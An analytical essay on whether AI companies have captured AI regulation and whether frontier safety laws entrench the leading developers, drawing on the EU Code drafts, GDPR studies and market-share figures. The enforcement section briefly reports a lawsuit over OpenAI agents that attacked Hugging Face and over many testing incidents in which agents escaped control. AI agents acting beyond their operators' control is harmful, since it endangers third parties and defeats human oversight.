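The public interest is the hardest part to define. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees agreed much less on goals such as innovation, fairness and competitiveness. Someone who thinks the law should mainly protect innovation will see a weaker testing duty as an improvement.

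Carpenter suggests a practical way round this in an essay that ProMarket republished. He would treat the statutes a legislature has passed as a statement of the public interest, then ask whether policy has departed from them in the industry's favour. This test works for an agency or for the EU Code, which applies an existing law. It doesn't help with California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, where any capture would have happened in the legislature itself, so critics of those laws have to defend their own standard of the public interest.

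People who allege capture often offer a motive in place of the required evidence of action and intent. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case. If neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should investigate the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone.

### Why getting what you asked for proves little

When a company asks for a clause and gets it, capture is only one possible explanation. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that few studies have separated capture from other explanations.

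A company may get the rule it wants because it is right. The EU Code's drafters dropped a requirement to spend a fixed share of engineering hours on risk assessment after industry objected, and they had good reasons to. Officials may also have already wanted the same thing as the company, since legislators and developers can both have reason to fear a disaster.

Another government may have applied the pressure, for example through the US mission's letter opposing the Code (Euronews, 2025). Or the clause may be the result of a compromise among legislators. Negotiators settled the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left much of the detail to the Code.

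These explanations can overlap with capture. Corporate Europe Observatory believes that large technology companies used the US government to attack European rules. If the companies asked for the letter, the industry was acting through the government, but someone would have to show that they asked for it.

A little probability shows how much a match is worth:

odds of capture after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with capture ÷ chance of it without)

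Suppose an observer thinks capture is as likely as not. If companies get the clause they want in 90 percent of captured processes and 60 percent of honest ones, learning that a company got its clause raises the probability of capture from 50 percent to only 60 percent. Suppose the observer instead finds a memo in which an official calls the clause harmful but concedes it to please the company. If such memos turn up in 30 percent of captured processes and 2 percent of honest ones, the memo raises the probability from 50 percent to about 94 percent. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real evidence.

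### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, starting with the most informative.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar rules made under less industry access | Whether the rule would probably have been different without the industry | Whether something else differed between the cases |
| Text matched across drafts and dated lobbying papers | That a particular request came before a particular change | Whether the drafters agreed with the request or got the idea elsewhere |
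| Lobbying papers alone | What a company wanted and that it acted | Whether anyone took any notice |
| Interviews with participants | Why people decided as they did | Whether they remember correctly and are being honest |
| Access logs | Who had the chance to influence a decision | What they said and whether it worked |
| Staff movements | Ties that might affect an official's judgement | Whether they did affect it |
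| Coding of news reports | Which tactics and arguments journalists report | How common or effective they are |

Comparison comes first because only it directly addresses what would have happened otherwise. Good comparisons are rare, though. New York copied much of its law from California, so the two states don't count as separate cases. CDT compares the Code's third draft with the 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose experts classed harm to privacy and the environment as systemic risks. The draft made both optional. But the Code's drafters had to use the AI Act's definition of "systemic", while the report's experts could choose their own, which could explain the difference without any lobbying.

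Matched text can mislead because officials can take a company's idea and put it in their own words, or cite a company without doing what it asked. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Access logs are more useful when combined with other evidence. The European Commission's (2025) announcement of provider workshops shows only who would attend. But Nemitz and Oueslati reported that only a few American companies had seen the latest text, and according to IAPP, a group of European legislators then alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency. Exclusive access followed by late cuts is more suspicious than either alone, though it still doesn't show who asked for the cuts.

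Staff moves between industry and the regulator are weak evidence of capture because they are hard to avoid. A regulator with no former industry staff might be independent but unable to do its job.

### Birhane and colleagues' 249 cases

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue the ways in which AI companies capture regulation. They identified 27 patterns, which they call mechanisms, in five groups:

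- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicts of interest, such as the revolving door
- influence over the market, such as standards that a group of companies sets for everyone
- evasion of the law, from ignoring it to retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the first global AI summit in Britain, the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and the later summits in Seoul and Paris. They sampled these from 181 relevant Reuters articles, which they had narrowed down from 24,629 Google News results. In a public summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 articles as coming from around the four events,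 but according to the paper, only the Reuters stories did.

They found 249 cases.

| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 79 | 170 |
| Cases per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no case | 0 | 11 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40 percent | 3 percent |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24 percent | 5 percent |
| Articles with an argument used to justify capture | 52 percent | 48 percent |
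| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24 percent | 13 percent |
| "Red tape" | 28 percent | 11 percent |
| Competitiveness | 24 percent | 8 percent |

The most common groups were influence over public debate and evasion of the law, including copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour law. Across both sets, 49 articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were the next most common.

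The researchers sorted these arguments into eleven types, none of which calls for stricter rules. This is limited evidence that companies in the news mostly want weaker regulation, which would be corrosive capture if they got it at the public's expense. The evidence is limited because people looking for arguments that justify capture might not have counted a company's sincere-sounding case for licences.

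The number 249 depends a good deal on judgement. Two people coded each article separately. Before comparing notes, they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, at least one pattern in common for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out cases where either of them still thought the evidence was insufficient. The procedure is reasonable, but another pair of coders could easily have reached a different total.

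More seriously, many of the patterns are ordinary politics. Lobbying counts even when it fails. "Playing victim" covers public complaints about unfair rules, even justified ones. A company that ignores copyright law breaks the law, but it has captured a regulator only if it has persuaded the regulator not to enforce it. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, most of the 249 cases concern industry action, and few include the evidence needed to show that policy shifted or why.

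Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to measure how far capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the patterns affected regulation. Yet they say that the study demonstrates the "extent and breadth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their caveats are correct, so the study can't support that conclusion.

A sample of news reports can't measure how often companies use each pattern of influence, because reporters cover what is new and what they can find out, and they miss meetings that stay private. Lobbying appeared in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, but that doesn't mean AI companies rarely lobby. The average number of patterns per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or journalists may have become more interested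 in the subject. The list of 27 patterns can still help an investigator decide where to look.

### Testing one change in the EU Code

The third draft of the EU Code downgraded discrimination from a mandatory risk to an optional one. This change is a good test case for Carpenter's requirements because the drafts and parts of the lobbying papers are public.

The AI Act is the obvious standard for the public interest here, but its wording supports both sides. It limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, but it also counts harm to fundamental rights among the effects that matter. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the Act protested that making it voluntary to address such risks "was never the intention". They should know what they intended, but they were writing more than a year after the negotiations and could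 not change the text they had agreed to.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The drafters wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most capable models, and they thought other laws dealt better with the rest.

CDT has a strong answer to the argument about other laws. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce, and it may be unable to remove a bias from the model itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights. CDT also cites research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against African American English even as they understood it better,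 so some discrimination may grow with capability.

The change therefore probably moved the Code away from what the Act was meant to protect, although a reasonable lawyer could disagree. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is not the right baseline for this judgement. It warned that even unchanged passages might not be permanent, because the drafters might not have got to them yet.

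Google and Microsoft clearly wanted the change, and both asked for it in writing. But they sent those papers to member states, and there is no public evidence that the drafters read them. The companies could have made the same request directly in the provider workshops. Not every provider wanted the same list, however. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* objected to the risks that remained mandatory.

Pressure from Washington is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. The US mission's letter became public only in late April, well after the third draft, but Vice President JD Vance had already attacked European regulation at the Paris summit in February. But general hostility to the Code doesn't explain why discrimination in particular came off the list. The drafters' reading of the Act is a better explanation,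 though an imperfect one, because manipulation stayed on the list even though weaker models can arguably manipulate people too.

The evidence shows the request, the motive and the change, but not that the request caused the change. In the same summary, the drafters wrote that they had renamed another risk "following stakeholder feedback", but they mentioned no such feedback on discrimination. Lobbying may have played no part, or the drafters may have preferred not to mention it.

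The drafters' working file on the list of risks, with dated versions from December 2024 to March 2025 and the attached comments, is the document most likely to show what caused the change. If the drafters adopted the narrow reading before any company asked for it, the companies didn't cause the change. If an official told the drafters that Google would refuse to sign unless assessing discrimination risks became optional, the case for capture would be strong. Minutes of the provider workshops would be the next best evidence, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that other participants never received them. EU law lets people request documents from the Commission, although the Commission can withhold some to protect its internal deliberations.

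### Too little proof and too much

Critics can set the standard of proof for capture so low that every rule would count as captured. Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce the true purpose of a regulation from its effects. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace safety and environmental rules hit small firms harder, and they called the rules predatory. They rejected the idea that this gap was an innocent by-product, partly because they thought the agencies' enforcement had widened it. The enforcement evidence was relevant, but the gap itself shows little, because almost any fixed cost, such as the cost of a fire door, hits small firms harder.

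Evidence can't support an accusation of capture that nothing could refute. If a critic would expect the same evidence with or without capture, the ratio in the formula above is one, and the evidence doesn't change the odds.

A test for capture can also demand too much proof. Carpenter and Moss require that an industry "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. Companies rarely write down that they want to harm the public, and many sincerely believe that their interests match the public's. Under a strict reading, only a confession would meet the requirement. If 2 percent of captured processes produced a confession, finding none would lower a 50 percent probability of capture only to 49.5 percent. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

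A more workable test of intent is whether a company sought a change knowing which protection it would remove. Google and Microsoft meet that test on discrimination because they named the protection in their request. They could still have believed that other laws would provide the same protection.

How much proof we need should also depend on what we plan to do with it. The Commission could publish workshop minutes without proof of capture, and it could restore the duty on discrimination simply because the duty is a good idea. Publicly accusing named companies of turning a rule against the public requires much better evidence.

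### How the accusation serves opponents of regulation

Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?* calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea", and that looseness helps opponents of regulation. Dickinson warns that lawmakers who rush to protect people from AI may expose those people to capture, because regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industries. That may be true, but the same argument applies to drug testing and air traffic control, so a legislator can't use it to decide whether a particular AI law is better than none.

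Ball uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator, but he concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. He also expects pressure from groups whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies.

Carpenter and Moss give an example of how a diagnosis of capture can lead to a campaign against rules in general. In 2002 the economist Simeon Djankov and three colleagues published a study of the rules for starting a business in many countries. They concluded that strict rules brought no visible social benefit and mainly helped politicians and officials. Djankov and his colleagues at the World Bank then set up a programme to promote looser rules around the world. Those rules may well have needed loosening, but the four economists treated regulation as either good or captured, which did not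 allow for a useful rule that an industry had partly weakened.

Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency under President George W. Bush, wrote in an endorsement of Carpenter and Moss's book that people often invoke capture to question a regulation "for any of a number of agendas". Wei and colleagues similarly doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture in AI, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. People who want stricter rules can also misuse the word by calling every concession to industry "capture" without arguing that the concession was a mistake.

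The Tobin Project's *Conclusion* to the same book says that past claims of capture have often been "greatly exaggerated" because accusers overlooked existing defences such as judicial review, public comment periods and the press. People who accuse AI companies of capture therefore have reason to focus on processes where those defences were weak. California and New York debated their laws in elected legislatures, but the public saw no new draft of the EU Code in the last four months of drafting, and the companies' leaders drafted the principles of the White House accord themselves.

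## Whether frontier safety rules have entrenched the leading developers

There is little evidence so far that frontier safety rules have entrenched the leading developers. But the rules are new and cover few companies, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much. Economists have studied the EU's data protection law for longer, and some found it strengthened Google and Facebook, at least for a while.

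### What entrenchment would look like

A rule entrenches the leading developers if it makes their position more secure than it would be without the rule. OpenAI or Anthropic could gain customers without such a rule by building better models.

Several signs would support the charge, but each has another possible cause.

| Sign of entrenchment | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Fewer new developers reach the frontier | Training costs rise faster than new developers can raise money |
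| Developers leave the market and blame compliance | Compliance is a less embarrassing reason than a weak product |
| The leaders' combined market share rises | The leaders have better models or easier access to customers |
| Challengers delay or withhold releases where rules are strict | Other laws, such as data protection |
| Regulators mostly penalise challengers | Challengers break more rules |

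### The market in 2025 and 2026

The best-known estimates of market share come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. By its figures, OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Their combined share rose from 69 to 88 percent, which looks like entrenchment, but most of that rise came before August 2025, when the first of these rules, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, began to apply.

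The result also depends on the measure. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so that one company with 50 percent counts for more than two with 25 percent each. For these three companies alone:

2023: 50² + 12² + 7² = 2,693

2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

The index hardly moved because OpenAI lost its dominance while the three companies together took business from everyone else. OpenAI lost almost half its market share in two years, so it is not well entrenched, although the three companies as a group may be.

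Some challengers gave up before the rules applied. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders and Google hired Character.AI's. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for its models. Since then, no developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice for its exit from the market.

Investors have kept funding new developers. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Reflection AI, which plans to publish open-weight models, raised the same amount in October, less than two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's new company in Paris, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, after the EU's duties had begun to apply. The rules didn't deter these investors, but the number who stayed away because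 of them is unknown.

Comparing prices before and after a law takes effect can easily mislead. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $1.25 for GPT-5 in August 2025. It released GPT-5.2 at $1.75 in December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. If OpenAI had released the model in January instead, an analyst might have wrongly blamed the law for the 40 percent increase.

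The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight developers have also been catching up, at least in cyber skills. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. This competition gives the American companies a reason to want protection, but also suggests that they don't yet have it.

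Companies have withheld some models from the EU, but the best-known case has little to do with frontier safety. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable. In April 2025, Llama 4's licence still excluded companies based in the EU. Meta's main dispute was with data protection regulators, who had objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. Its absence also left more room for smaller European developers such as Mistral.

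### Chips, capital, data and distribution

The AI market was already prone to concentration before governments passed any frontier safety law. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training one is very expensive but serving another customer costs little. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and $10 a year on serving each customer. Its first-year cost per customer is $110 if it has 10 million customers, but $15 if it has 200 million. A developer with 10 million customers would struggle to match the prices of one with 200 million, even without safety rules.

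Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce, and many start-ups depend on large technology companies for money. Vipra and Korinek list Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce among the investors in Cohere. Distribution matters too, since Google can put its models into its search engine and Android phones without finding new customers. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among models behind the frontier.

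The cost of complying with safety rules looks small compared with the capital that a frontier developer needs. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026, and even a compliance cost of $25 million a year would be less than a thousandth of that. A start-up that can't raise billions probably won't reach the frontier, whatever legislators do.

Vipra and Korinek warn that a concentrated market may lead to more regulatory capture, so if researchers found that powerful companies and favourable rules tend to occur together, they would still have to work out which came first.

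### Whom enforcement has hit

So far, American enforcement has fallen mainly on OpenAI, one of the leading developers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 16, 2026, in a complaint centred on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were pressing the company for answers.

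The California Attorney General's lawsuit, however, isn't a clear test of the new safety laws. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. California could bring a similar case against a start-up, because the older laws have no $500 million revenue threshold.

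The civil penalties may be small. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, about as much as OpenAI took in every 16 minutes in 2025. But a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct and change its practices, which could cost the company much more if ordered.

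No penalty under SB 53 or fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI rejected a February accusation that it had violated SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI Office's requests about copyright are more likely than its safety questions to burden small companies, because the copyright requests reached well beyond the frontier developers.

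In January 2025, however, Italy's data protection regulator blocked the app of a challenger, DeepSeek, because of how the company handled personal data. The same regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so the DeepSeek block doesn't look like favouritism towards the leader.

Enforcement pressure can also lead a company to support stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing. If California kept its revenue threshold, other large developers such as Google and Anthropic would bear most of the cost, so the request is weak evidence of a plan to keep out start-ups.

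### Three studies of the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is the best-studied precedent. It restricts how organisations use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Economists have examined its effects on website suppliers, mobile apps and venture capital.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. During 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the largest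 suppliers, so market concentration among suppliers, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171.

Google and Facebook accounted for the increase. Without them, the HHI would have fallen by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. The proportion of websites using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent, but other suppliers lost more, so Facebook's share of all links between websites and suppliers rose from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. The law had the same effect as a successful attempt to raise rivals' costs, though European regulators probably did not intend to help Facebook.

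Concentration rose by a similar amount on websites with and without a known consent tool, so consumers don't seem to have caused the rise by refusing consent to unfamiliar companies. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because the suppliers offered better products or less legal risk.

Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no suitable comparison group of unaffected websites, so they put more weight on the sudden change in the first week than on the later recovery. They observed which suppliers each website used, but not what those suppliers charged. Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Meanwhile, companies developed their own norms for compliance,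 much as Edelman found in employment law.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of the available apps and cut new releases by 47 percent. They also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

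Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, continuing an earlier decline.

This objection is strong against the finding about apps leaving, but weaker against the finding about new apps. Janßen and colleagues showed that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. In both stores, though, the fall began before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or they may have found fewer good opportunities in a crowded market.

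For venture investment, economists had a better comparison. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European start-ups with American ones, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the EU − change in the United States

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in technology investment. The first version of the study, which used data up to September 2018, found 17.6 percent fewer weekly deals in the EU relative to the United States. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For companies up to three years old, the drop was 30.3 percent.

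Investors can move their money, which complicates the comparison. If the GDPR caused them to shift ten deals from Europe to the United States, the difference between the two would change by 20, so the estimated loss would be 20 deals rather than ten. Johnson (2023), who also co-wrote the website study, discusses such spillovers in a review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*. He adds that an unrelated shock to the European economy after May 2018 would bias many studies of the law.

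Jia and colleagues' finding is still the most relevant of the three to new developers, because it concerns funding for young companies. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors also became less likely to lead funding rounds for European ventures or to invest in them alone.

### What carries over to rules with size thresholds

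The GDPR applies to a one-person app developer as well as to Google. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place most of their duties on large developers, so the study of the GDPR's effect on apps is a poor guide to their effects. The EU's AI Act is closer to the GDPR because it places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model.

| How the GDPR may have helped large companies | State laws with a $500 million threshold | AI Act |
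|---|---|---|
| Small firms left because compliance cost too much | Unlikely, because most duties don't apply to them | Possible, though small firms can use simpler procedures |
| Customers dropped small suppliers to reduce their own legal risk | Possible, even for exempt suppliers | Possible |
| Investors avoided young companies with uncertain duties | Less likely, because the main duties start when a company is large | Possible |
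| Companies set their own norms while regulators did little | Likely, because the laws leave much to developers | Less likely, because the Code is more specific |

The effect on customers is the one to worry about most, because an exemption doesn't stop a cautious bank from preferring OpenAI.

Many of the website suppliers, however, made their money from personal data, which the GDPR restricted. The frontier laws mostly require developers to test models, write documents and report incidents, which doesn't threaten how they make money. We should therefore expect a smaller effect on most AI companies. The main exception is open-weight developers, if a rule assumes that they control their models after release.

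### Stronger comparisons

A simple before-and-after comparison can't yet show whether the rules have entrenched the leading developers. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the EU has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months, and the main duties in New York haven't started. The leading developers already had safety frameworks, and most small firms are exempt, so neither group had much reason to change when a law took effect. New models, chip supplies and Chinese competition were also changing the market.

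Economists often compare companies just above a legal threshold with those just below it, because the two groups are otherwise similar. This works well with thousands of companies, but the state laws probably cover about five. Suppose that researchers found five similar exempt companies, and that two of the ten then left the market. Even if the law had no effect, the chance that both would come from the covered group is:

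(5 ÷ 10) × (4 ÷ 9) = 22 percent

Such a comparison would also measure the burden of being covered rather than entrenchment. To test for entrenchment, researchers should compare the smaller covered companies with the largest ones. For example, they could check whether a developer that passes $500 million in revenue in 2027 slows its releases or loses customers relative to OpenAI and Google once it has to comply.

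California may provide more cases if it changes which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats that choice as one the state still has to make. Researchers could then compare companies that moved into or out of the law's scope with those that didn't.

Another test is to check how many models fall just below the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If developers were limiting their models to avoid the rules, that number would be unusually high. The AI Office could ask developers for their compute figures.

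Release dates are easier to collect. Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a model that reaches Britain before the EU has probably not been held back by data protection law alone. Researchers could then compare challengers with leaders:

extra delay for challengers = challengers' average EU delay after Britain − leaders' average EU delay after Britain

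If challengers took 60 days longer to release in the EU than in Britain, and leaders took 20 days longer, the challengers' extra delay would be 40 days. Researchers would need the same figures from before August 2025 to check whether challengers already had a longer delay than leaders. They would also have to exclude delays that companies attribute to other EU laws, such as the Digital Markets Act.

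Comparing American states would be less useful, because a developer that changes its practices for California will probably use them everywhere. Johnson describes the same problem with the GDPR, whose effects spread well beyond Europe.

The most informative study might copy the design of the one on websites. Many software companies publish lists of the subcontractors that handle their customers' data, and these lists often name AI suppliers. Researchers could record the lists every month and see whether companies drop small developers when a new law takes effect. They could also check whether banks and hospitals, which worry more about legal risk, drop small developers more often than other customers do.

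### The strongest evidence on each side

The strongest evidence for entrenchment comes from another industry, where websites under legal pressure tended to keep Google and drop its competitors. A bank choosing between OpenAI and Cohere faces a similar decision, and being exempt from the state laws wouldn't necessarily help Cohere. But most of the effect on websites lasted only months, and nobody appears to have measured a similar effect in AI.

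The strongest evidence against entrenchment is that open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, gained ground while the first rules were in force. If the rules protect the American leaders at all, they haven't protected them from these rivals, which currently threaten their prices. The evidence is less reassuring for American and European start-ups, which depend more on customers and investors where the rules apply.
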